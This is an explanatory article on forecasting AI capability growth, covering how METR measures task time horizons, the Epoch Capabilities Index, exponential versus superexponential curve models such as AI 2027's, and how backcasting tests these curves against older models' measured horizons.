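# Backcasting AI capability trends to test exponential and superexponential growth models

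## What is being measured, and why the shape of growth matters

Forecasters trying to predict when very capable AI systems will arrive usually fit a curve to past values of some measure of capability and extend it. Their forecasts depend heavily on the kind of curve they choose. Exponential growth doubles the measure at regular intervals, while under superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the last, so the same milestone can arrive years earlier. Forecasters can test a curve before its predicted dates arrive by backcasting, which means running the curve backwards to see whether it agrees with what AI systems could do in earlier years.

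Most of the dispute over backcasts is about one data series, the time horizons measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to write custom code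 for graphics chips so that a tool for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

The researchers then timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they did the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

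Next came the models. Each one attempted each task about eight times inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands and see the results. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task had a graded score it set the bar at human performance. For each model it then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

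$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot \beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit yields two numbers per model, $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

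The same curve also gives the 80% horizon. With natural logarithms, setting the probability to 0.8 gives $\log t = \log h - 1.39/\beta$, so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. At that value, a model's success rate declines gradually past the 50% horizon, to roughly 36% on tasks twice as long and 12% on tasks ten times as long.

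The ratio can be much larger. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR warns against treating the 80% figure as a separate measurement in a note on its method's limits. The method fits the whole curve with only two parameters, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

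Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. Every doubling has the same height on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The procedure doesn't force the points to fall along a line. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told a reporter that the group had not expected one so straight, according to an article carried by The Indian Express.

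### What the number means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work on its own, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed on several times faster than people do. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of that length, and the model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

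The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's note on limits puts horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. Horizons vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's coding agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that take humans two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight hours. That would mean a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, when the best models had far longer horizons on METR's tests.

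Part of this difference may come from how the human times are measured. METR times people who are new to the task, and when Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of some of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. A constant discrepancy would not change the shape of growth. If every horizon is ten times too long, the line on the logarithmic chart sits higher but has the same slope. However, a discrepancy that changes over the years can bend the line.

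### The values so far

METR has revised its time-horizon measurements several times, so a series that goes back to 2019 has to combine figures from different versions. The original task suite, from March 2025, is called Time Horizon 1 (TH1). In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1 (METR, 2026). METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, and its long-term trend line uses their old values. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting.

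The table's GPT-2 value comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the rounded GPT-3.5 value comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The rows from GPT-4 to GPT-5 use METR's January 2026 figures. The later rows come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party page that reproduces METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, after the correction.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Version |
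|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | none given | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | none given | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | TH1.1, January 2026 |
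| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | TH1.1, corrected; above METR's 16-hour limit |

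METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, so GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the table with a usable estimate. The intervals matter as much as the point estimates because they can be wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end is more than eleven times the lower.

The estimate for the oldest model, GPT-2, is also uncertain. According to METR's note, whether its horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope of the trend. That is fair for a line through many models over six years, but the difference is about two and a half doublings, and it matters more for a backcast because rival curves are furthest apart at the earliest points.

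*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, and presents a newer series. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the series adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the earlier suites. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. For tasks with checkable answers, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, well past the old limit. The figure is second-hand,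 rounded and without an interval, and it comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), does not depend on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. Naam reports this rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that both measures overstate what AI does in real work. If the rule holds, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and a line that curves upwards corresponds to superexponential growth.

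Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every 130 days. Metavert gives 129 days for METR's own fit to the 50% horizons of models since 2023. The match is partly expected, because the five-point rule came from METR's models.

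A further problem with using the index to judge the shape of growth is that an ECI point has no meaning outside the index, whereas an hour of human work means the same thing whatever the models do. Naam describes the scale as designed to reflect exponential growth. A straight ECI line is therefore evidence of exponential horizons only as far as the five-point rule stays constant, and nobody can check the rule at horizons that METR's tasks do not reach.

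Companies also keep their own versions of the index, which track their own models. OpenAI's has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic's has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A steeper slope in a company's index can mean that the company is catching up with the frontier, that the frontier is moving faster, or both.

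### Exponential, superexponential and the backcast

For illustration, suppose the horizon today is one hour and the next doubling takes four months. If growth is exponential, every doubling takes four months, so ten doublings take 40 months and bring the horizon to 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which is one kind of superexponential growth. The first three doublings take just under 11 months instead of 12, a difference that would be hard to notice in data as noisy as METR's. Ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. Twenty doublings, which bring the horizon to more than 500 working years, take 35 months instead of 80.

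The 10% figure is only one choice. "Superexponential" covers any curve whose doubling time shrinks, whether quickly, slowly or only after some date, so a test that rules out one such curve does not rule out the others.

The same two curves also diverge when extended into the past. Ten doublings below one hour is a horizon of about 3.5 seconds. The exponential curve puts systems of that level 40 months in the past. On the superexponential curve, each doubling took longer than the one after it, so the 3.5-second systems lie almost 75 months back. A forecaster can compare these dates with existing estimates, since METR has values for models as old as GPT-2. Backcasting is appealing because it can show that a curve is wrong using data that already exists, without waiting until 2030.

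### How much rides on the shape

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That three-year range assumes that growth is exponential.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, lets the shape of growth vary in its forecasting model. The model's doubling difficulty growth factor is the ratio of the work each doubling takes to the work the previous one took. At 1, every doubling takes the same amount of work, and steady effort produces exponential growth. Below 1, each doubling takes less work than the last, and growth is superexponential. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that could take over the coding work of an AI company. According to METR's note on limits, changing the growth factor alone can move the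 forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

The 22-year spread from one parameter matters more because, according to METR, the data do not fix that parameter closely. METR accepts in its note that there is a good argument for superexponential growth at some point, since an AI with fully general human abilities would presumably have no upper limit on the length of task it could do, and a horizon can become infinite only if its doublings speed up. But METR says there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

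The 2028 and 2050 dates are the ends of a range of outputs from the model as it stood around the start of 2026, and they are not necessarily equally likely. thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, in a November 2026 update that followed METR's assessment of Anthropic.

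## The growth curves and what each implies about the past

One growth factor can move a forecast by two decades because of the way it enters the curve, so it helps to write the curves out. Let $H(t)$ be the horizon at time $t$ and $H_0$ its value on a chosen starting date, with $t$ negative for earlier dates. Then

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,n(t)}$$

where $n(t)$ is the number of doublings since the start. For dates before the start $n$ is negative and counts halvings. On a logarithmic chart, $n$ is the height of the curve above or below its starting point.

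For exponential growth, $n = t/T_0$, where $T_0$ is the doubling time. The curve has two free parameters, $H_0$ and $T_0$. It stays finite at every future date, and going back in time it halves every $T_0$ without reaching zero. A forecaster who picks a doubling time from recent data must therefore accept the same doubling time for 2019.

### Doublings that shrink by a fixed fraction

The curve at the center of the backcasting dispute comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the part of *AI 2027* that estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* describes the superexponential case in words, saying that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*,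 by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, turns this rule into an equation.

Call the fraction by which each doubling shrinks $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the growth factor $d$ is $1-\alpha$, or 0.9. The first doubling takes $T_0$, the next takes $T_0(1-\alpha)$, the one after that $T_0(1-\alpha)^2$, and so on. The time needed for $n$ doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

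Rearranging gives $(1-\alpha)^n = 1 - \alpha t/T_0$, and taking logarithms gives

$$n(t) = \frac{\ln(1 - \alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The formula is derived by counting whole doublings, but it also works for fractions of a doubling and for dates before the start. Its three free parameters are $H_0$, $T_0$ and $\alpha$.

As $n$ grows, $(1-\alpha)^n$ approaches zero and the total time approaches $T_0/\alpha$. Infinitely many doublings fit into that finite time, so the horizon becomes infinite at $t = T_0/\alpha$. This date is the curve's finite-time singularity, and it does not depend on $H_0$. After the singularity, the formula involves the logarithm of a negative number. When titotal used *AI 2027*'s values to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

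Writing $t_s$ for $T_0/\alpha$ puts the same curve in a form that makes its past easier to see:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_s}\right)^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is about 6.6. The doubling time is proportional to the time left before $t_s$, so it falls to zero as the singularity approaches and grows without limit going back in time.

### The 15-minute example

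Lifland and Jurkovic start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability. Their central estimate for the first doubling is 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They reached it by weighing METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 against a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the singularity comes 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028.

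The table compares that curve with two exponentials that pass through the same 15 minutes. It leaves out any speed-up of research by AI.

| Months from start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Exponential, 4.5 months | Exponential, 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −72 | 1.7 seconds | 0.014 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| −24 | 54 seconds | 22 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
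| +24 | 38 hours | 10 hours | 2.7 hours |
| +36 | about 5 working years | 64 hours | 8.8 hours |
| +45 | infinite | 256 hours | 22 hours |

Two years before the start, the shrinking-doublings curve lies between the two exponentials. It crosses the seven-month line about four years before the start, at a horizon of seven seconds. Six years before the start, it is above both lines, and each doubling takes about a year.

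A backcast can easily distinguish the superexponential curve from the 4.5-month exponential, because six years back they differ by a factor of about 120. Distinguishing it from the seven-month exponential is much harder, because at the same date they differ by a factor of only 2.3, less than the uncertainty in GPT-2's horizon. Yet 24 months after the start, these two curves differ by a factor of 14, and after 45 months the superexponential curve is infinite.

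The choice of $\alpha$ affects both the projected future and the implied past. With the same 15-minute starting horizon and 4.5-month first doubling, if each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, the singularity comes after 15 months, and the horizon six years before the start is about 30 seconds. If each takes 8% less time, the singularity comes after 56 months, and the earlier horizon is about one second. Large values of $\alpha$ imply early systems much better than the ones METR measured, while small values imply pasts that are hard to tell apart.

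Lifland and Jurkovic also gave 10% of their probability to a subexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% more time than the last. This curve has no future singularity, but its doublings get shorter going back in time, so the horizon halves infinitely many times in the 45 months before the start. The horizon is about 3.5 seconds two years before the start and reaches zero in mid-2021, two years after the release of GPT-2. The curve therefore cannot describe the years before 2021, even if it forecasts a slowdown well.

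### Starting from a nanosecond

Because the singularity date depends only on $T_0$ and $\alpha$, a much less capable AI would seem to reach an infinite horizon on the same day. This is one of titotal's central objections. A forecaster could start with a horizon of one nanosecond and require a horizon of a trillion years for a superhuman coder, and the curve would still reach it before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had tried something similar with the full simulation, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

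The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the experiment. It argues that the reasons for expecting faster doublings concern task length, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon, not the date. An AI with a lower horizon would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. On this view, anyone who lowers $H_0$ should also raise $T_0$, which moves the whole curve later.

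On *AI 2027*'s central curve, an AI that started with a time horizon of one millisecond, almost 20 doublings below 15 minutes, would need about three years for its next doubling and 26 years to reach 15 minutes. From 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 160 years. In each case, the singularity would be delayed by the same amount.

This reply answers the objection logically, and it also makes the curve easier to test. If each horizon has its own doubling time, then the doubling that began at 1.7 seconds must have taken almost a year, which forecasters can check against the data. But the practical problem behind the objection remains. Forecasters estimate $T_0$ separately from $H_0$, and the time until the singularity is proportional to their estimate of $T_0$. With $\alpha$ held at 0.1, Lifland and Jurkovic's interval of 2.5 to 9 months for $T_0$ puts the singularity 25 to 90 months after the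 start. Their original simulation held $\alpha$ at 0.1 in every superexponential run, and Lifland added uncertainty about $\alpha$ in May 2025.

### Other ways to bend the line

The table below lists the main alternatives to a doubling time that shrinks by a fixed fraction with each doubling. It also includes the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. The parameters $A$, $B$, $b$, $c$, $C$ and $r$ are positive, and $p$ is greater than 1.

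| Curve | Formula | Free parameters | Future | Past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | $H = C/(t_s - t)$ | 2 | infinite at $t_s$ | falls slowly, in proportion to $1/(t_s - t)$ |
| Quadratic in log horizon | $H = H_0\,2^{Bt + At^2}$ | 3 | always finite | lowest at $t = -B/2A$, and higher before that |
| Power law in log horizon | $H = H_a\,2^{C(t - t_a)^p}$ | 4 | always finite | flat at $t_a$, usually undefined before it |
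| Double exponential | $\log_2 H = a + b\,e^{ct}$ | 3 | always finite | levels off at $2^a$ |
| Logistic | $H = K/(1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)})$ | 3 | levels off at $K$ | becomes an exponential |

The plain hyperbola is the shrinking-doublings curve with $\alpha = 0.5$, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. It falls very slowly going back in time. A hyperbola that passes through 15 minutes and becomes infinite 45 months later gives a horizon of almost six minutes six years before the 15-minute point, when the best models actually had horizons of seconds. Forecasters who describe time horizons as growing hyperbolically usually need the extra parameter $k$ to avoid this.

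The quadratic curve also speeds up but never becomes infinite, so evidence that growth has sped up is not by itself evidence for a singularity. titotal calls this curve "quadexp" and fitted it to METR's 80% horizons alongside the shrinking-doublings curve. Both fits started at 9.5 minutes and followed the data about equally well. The shrinking-doublings fit had a first doubling of 0.3855 years and an $\alpha$ of 8.38%, which puts the singularity 4.6 years after the start. It gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the quadratic fit gave a horizon of a few months.

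The quadratic rises again if it is extended far enough into the past. With titotal's fitted values, $A = 0.1$ and $B = 2.17$ with time in years, its lowest point is almost 11 years before the start, so it implies that AI systems before about 2014 had longer horizons than those of 2014. That is implausible, but it doesn't matter if the curve only has to describe the period since GPT-2. A power law in log horizon avoids the rise by having a definite starting date, but it needs a fourth parameter and doesn't cover systems older than that date.

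METR considered a double exponential in its original paper but decided against fitting one, because it includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case and could overfit data from so few models. When $c$ is small, $e^{ct}$ is nearly linear over the period of the data, so the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic chart. With a larger $c$, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed fraction per *year*, whereas in Lifland and Jurkovic's curve it shrinks by a fixed fraction per *doubling*. Because doublings come ever faster, only the per-doubling rule leads to a singularity.

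The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse. The *AI 2027* team drew an illustrative curve for its website, and the caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last. AI Futures Project later found that the code had applied the 15% to doublings of the *logarithm* of the horizon. The height of the line on the logarithmic chart grew as $e^{0.395\,t^{1.15}}$, which is similar to a double exponential. Unlike the curve described in the caption, this one never becomes infinite.

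Well before its midpoint $t_m$, a logistic curve is practically the same as an exponential with doubling time $\ln 2 / r$, so backcasting cannot distinguish the two. titotal drew a logistic curve that levels off at ten hours to illustrate how the recent gains might run out, and called the ten hours arbitrary. Models have since passed ten hours, but a higher ceiling would have fitted the earlier data just as well.

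### Speeding up in compute and speeding up in time

The AI Futures Project's models replace calendar time $t$ on the horizontal axis with effective compute, which is the amount of training compute needed to match a given AI using the training methods of a fixed reference date. Effective compute rises when companies use more chips and when they find better algorithms. The growth factor $d$ applies to the orders of magnitude of effective compute that each doubling takes, so the calendar dates also depend on how quickly companies add effective compute.

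As long as the logarithm of effective compute rises steadily, the two descriptions agree, and AI Futures Project considers that roughly true of recent years. It need not stay true. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates three things that could bend the horizon trend:

- Growth in compute, labor and data could slow, which would bend it downwards.
- AI could speed up AI research, which would bend it upwards.
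- Longer doublings could simply be easier, which would bend it upwards even if AI gave researchers no help at all.

*AI 2027*'s original model measured progress in "2024-months", each equal to a month of progress at the 2024 rate. If research runs at $v$ times that rate, the calendar doubling time is the doubling time in 2024-months divided by $v$. A doubling that needs 4.5 units takes about 4.1 months at $v = 1.1$ and 1.5 months at $v = 3$. The model set $v$ to the average of a rising speed for algorithmic progress and a constant speed of 1 for compute.

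As titotal pointed out, even the model's "exponential" case speeds up in calendar time because $v$ rises. The AI Futures Project has since added a note that the label describes growth before accounting for AI's help with research. In the superexponential case, each doubling needs fewer units and each unit takes less time, so the two effects compound.

In a backcast, a value of $d$ below 1 changes the length of every past doubling, while AI's effect on research speed changes the results very little, because AI gave researchers little help in those years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. A backcast to 2019 therefore tests $d$ and the doubling time, but provides almost no evidence about how much AI will speed up research in future.

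The downward bend may also be large. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth of the horizon as proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, the model's arrival date for an AI with a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend gives. In this model, the horizon grew exponentially in the past because compute did, and it would stop growing exponentially when compute did.

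AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, even though it expects the horizon to curve upwards. If both expectations are right, later doublings of the horizon will need fewer index points, so the rule of five points per doubling cannot last. An upward bend in the index would then suggest that AI is speeding up research or that compute is growing faster, while a bend in the horizon alone would suggest that doublings are getting easier.

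These causes look the same in calendar-time horizon data. A forecaster who takes a recent speed-up as evidence that $d$ is below 1, and then adds an AI research speed-up that has supposedly already begun, may count the same acceleration twice.

### Why longer doublings might be easier

The main argument for $d$ below 1, which METR accepts in its note on limits, is that an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. The argument assumes that building such an AI takes a finite amount of effective compute.

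Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure at first that any AI would have an infinite horizon. titotal quotes them as saying that METR grades AIs on their absolute success rate, not on whether they beat humans. The horizon stays finite as long as success becomes less likely on longer tasks. In METR's logistic formula, an infinite horizon would require $\beta$, the slope of the decline, to fall to zero. titotal also finds an infinite horizon hard to accept. Taken literally, it means tasks that would take a person infinite time, and even a thousand-year horizon would mean tasks that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years.

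AI Futures Project replies that much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of task length. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, then some tasks will always be out of reach. But METR defines length by how long people take, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it succeeds often enough at every task people can do. The project adds that the AI must work as fast as a typical human coder at the company and use no more than a proportionate share of the company's compute.

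Whether a superhuman AI's 80% horizon is finite depends on how its success rate changes as tasks get longer. The horizon is infinite if the success rate rises, or falls but levels off above 80%, and finite if the rate eventually drops below 80%. The AI Futures Project considers a finite horizon much less likely but does not dismiss it.

Its reasoning includes a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times faster. They can make 100 attempts in the time a normal coder needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the coders can tell when they have succeeded, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. So even a task that normal coders nearly always fail would be within the fast coders' 80% horizon. The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, but a coder who lacks the one idea that a project needs may fail for the same reason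 100 times.

A bigger weakness is that the argument leaves open when growth becomes faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before AIs overtake humans and then shoot up. The AI Futures Project concedes this is conceivable but considers such an abrupt change unlikely. METR's data cover time horizons from seconds to hours, and an argument about what must happen before the horizon reaches infinity gives little reason to expect superexponential growth in that range.

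The AI Futures Project's other argument does apply to the growth along the way. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes skill at long projects, such as making and revising plans, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A long project needs these skills repeatedly, at every level from the whole plan to its smallest parts. They also carry over between projects better than specialized knowledge does, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

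The original forecast contained a rougher, numerical version of this, suggesting that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. titotal found this consistent with the 10% rule, since each step is roughly six doublings and $0.9^6$ is about a half. But titotal doubts the claim itself, especially for language models, which depend on large amounts of training data. There are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job calls for someone with years of experience. titotal asks for a measurement of how difficulty changes with task length, which neither side has.

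In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic also argued for a more superexponential trend because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training ended, and Grok 3 after about one. titotal showed that the shrinking delay is more naturally a reason to expect a less superexponential trend. If the older models were finished months before their release dates, progress from them to the newest models took longer than the chart suggests, and some of the apparent speed-up comes from faster releases. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The forecast had also cited METR's faster trend since 2024, but the AI Futures Project now says that it relies more on the conceptual arguments than on that trend.

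Those arguments don't favor the model's specific curve. Lifland used his own coding experience to estimate how hard each doubling should be, and expected doublings to become substantially easier at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He therefore concluded that the fixed-fraction curve speeds up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. The AI Futures Project tried other functions, found none that was both comparably simple and a better match, and kept the curve with a median $d$ of 0.92. It chose not to go as low as 0.7, partly because such a curve backcasts poorly.

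In his May 2025 update to the original model, which came closer to his intuition, Lifland gave about a 90% chance that growth would become superexponential eventually, but only 25% that it already was. In most of the remaining runs, the horizon grows exponentially until it passes a threshold, such as 0.045 months (about one working day), and then each doubling takes less time than the last. titotal objected that Lifland gave no reason for this shape, and that a recent speed-up was weak support for a curve that is still exponential today. A backcast also can't distinguish this curve from a pure exponential, because the two are identical below the threshold and every AI model up to that point fits both equally well.

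## How a backward test is run and what its result can show

Even where two curves disagree about the past, the outcome of a backcast depends on how the forecaster runs it: which data go into the curve, which stay out, and where the curve starts. Forecasters have three procedures to choose from. All of them end by comparing a predicted horizon with a measured one, and the convenient unit for the gap is the doubling:

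$$\text{miss} = \log_2\frac{H_{\text{predicted}}}{H_{\text{measured}}}$$

A miss of +1 doubling means the curve predicts a horizon twice as long as the measured one, and a miss of −2 means it predicts one a quarter as long. Measuring misses in minutes would hide errors about early models. If the curve predicts 20 seconds for GPT-2 and the measured horizon is 2 seconds, the difference is only 18 seconds, but the miss is 3.3 doublings.

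### Three procedures

Running a forward model backwards takes a finished forecast and works out what it implies about earlier years:

1. Keep the parameter values that the forecast used, and start from a recent measured horizon.
2. Compute the horizon on the release date of an older AI model.
3. Compare it with the horizon that evaluators measured for that model, and record the miss.
4. Repeat for other old models, to see whether the misses grow with distance.

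In this test, the forecaster keeps the parameters fixed throughout, so the result applies to the forecast as published. A complicated model may also have other outputs to check, such as how much AI was speeding up research in a given year.

Retrodiction tests a kind of curve and lets the data choose the parameters:

1. Pick a cutoff date and set aside every measurement from before it.
2. Fit the curve to the later measurements only.
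3. Extend the fitted curve back past the cutoff.
4. Record the miss at each point that was set aside, or compare the fitted growth rate with the rate in the earlier data.

The forecaster chooses the type of curve and the cutoff before running the test. Changing the cutoff after seeing the errors would let the excluded data influence the forecast.

A rolling-origin test also leaves data out, but it predicts forwards:

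1. Pick a past date, the origin, and ignore every measurement made after it.
2. Fit the curve to what remains.
3. Predict the horizons of the models that came next, and record each miss along with how far ahead the prediction was.
4. Move the origin later and repeat.
5. Average the size of the misses separately for each distance, such as six months or a year ahead.

The type of curve and the fitting rule stay fixed, but the parameters are refitted at each origin. Of the three, this is the closest to how forecasters use a curve. They can also test an exponential and a superexponential from the same origins to see which has smaller forecast errors.

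A rolling-origin test on time horizons is partly a reconstruction, because METR published its first horizons in March 2025 and nobody could have extended the series from 2021 or 2023. METR has also revised old values, lowering the original GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Anyone who uses today's values to imitate a forecast from early 2025 is therefore using information that nobody had at the time.

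### From Claude Opus 4.5 back to GPT-4

The figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are enough for a small backcast by hand. They give Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes, slightly more than its value after METR's later correction. GPT-4 came out 986 days earlier, and its horizon is 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9. For a doubling time of $T$ days, an exponential curve through Claude Opus 4.5 puts GPT-4 at

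$$H = 320 \times 2^{-986/T} \text{ minutes}$$

METR gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go.

| Doubling time | Models in METR's fit | Doublings in 986 days | Backcast for GPT-4 | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 11.1 | 9 seconds | −4.6 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 7.5 | 1.7 minutes | −1.0 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | 5.0 | 10 minutes | +1.5 |

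Only the 131-day rate gives a value inside GPT-4's interval, and just barely. The starting value is also uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from 170 minutes, the 196-day rate gives GPT-4 a little over five minutes, which is inside its interval, so this backcast doesn't rule that rate out. The 89-day rate gives too low a value from any plausible start, since even 729 minutes leads back to only 20 seconds.

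However, letting each value move independently within its interval makes it too easy for a curve to fit. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors for different models are strongly correlated, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

The 89-day row is the best test of the three because its rate comes from data that exclude GPT-4. METR estimated the 131-day and 196-day rates from series that include GPT-4, so part of their success comes from having been fitted to it.

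The backcast at the 131-day rate is off by a whole doubling for a model that was included in the fit. This happens because the backcast starts from Claude Opus 4.5's measured value instead of the fitted line, so any error in that measurement carries over to every earlier date. A retrodiction avoids this problem by starting from the line.

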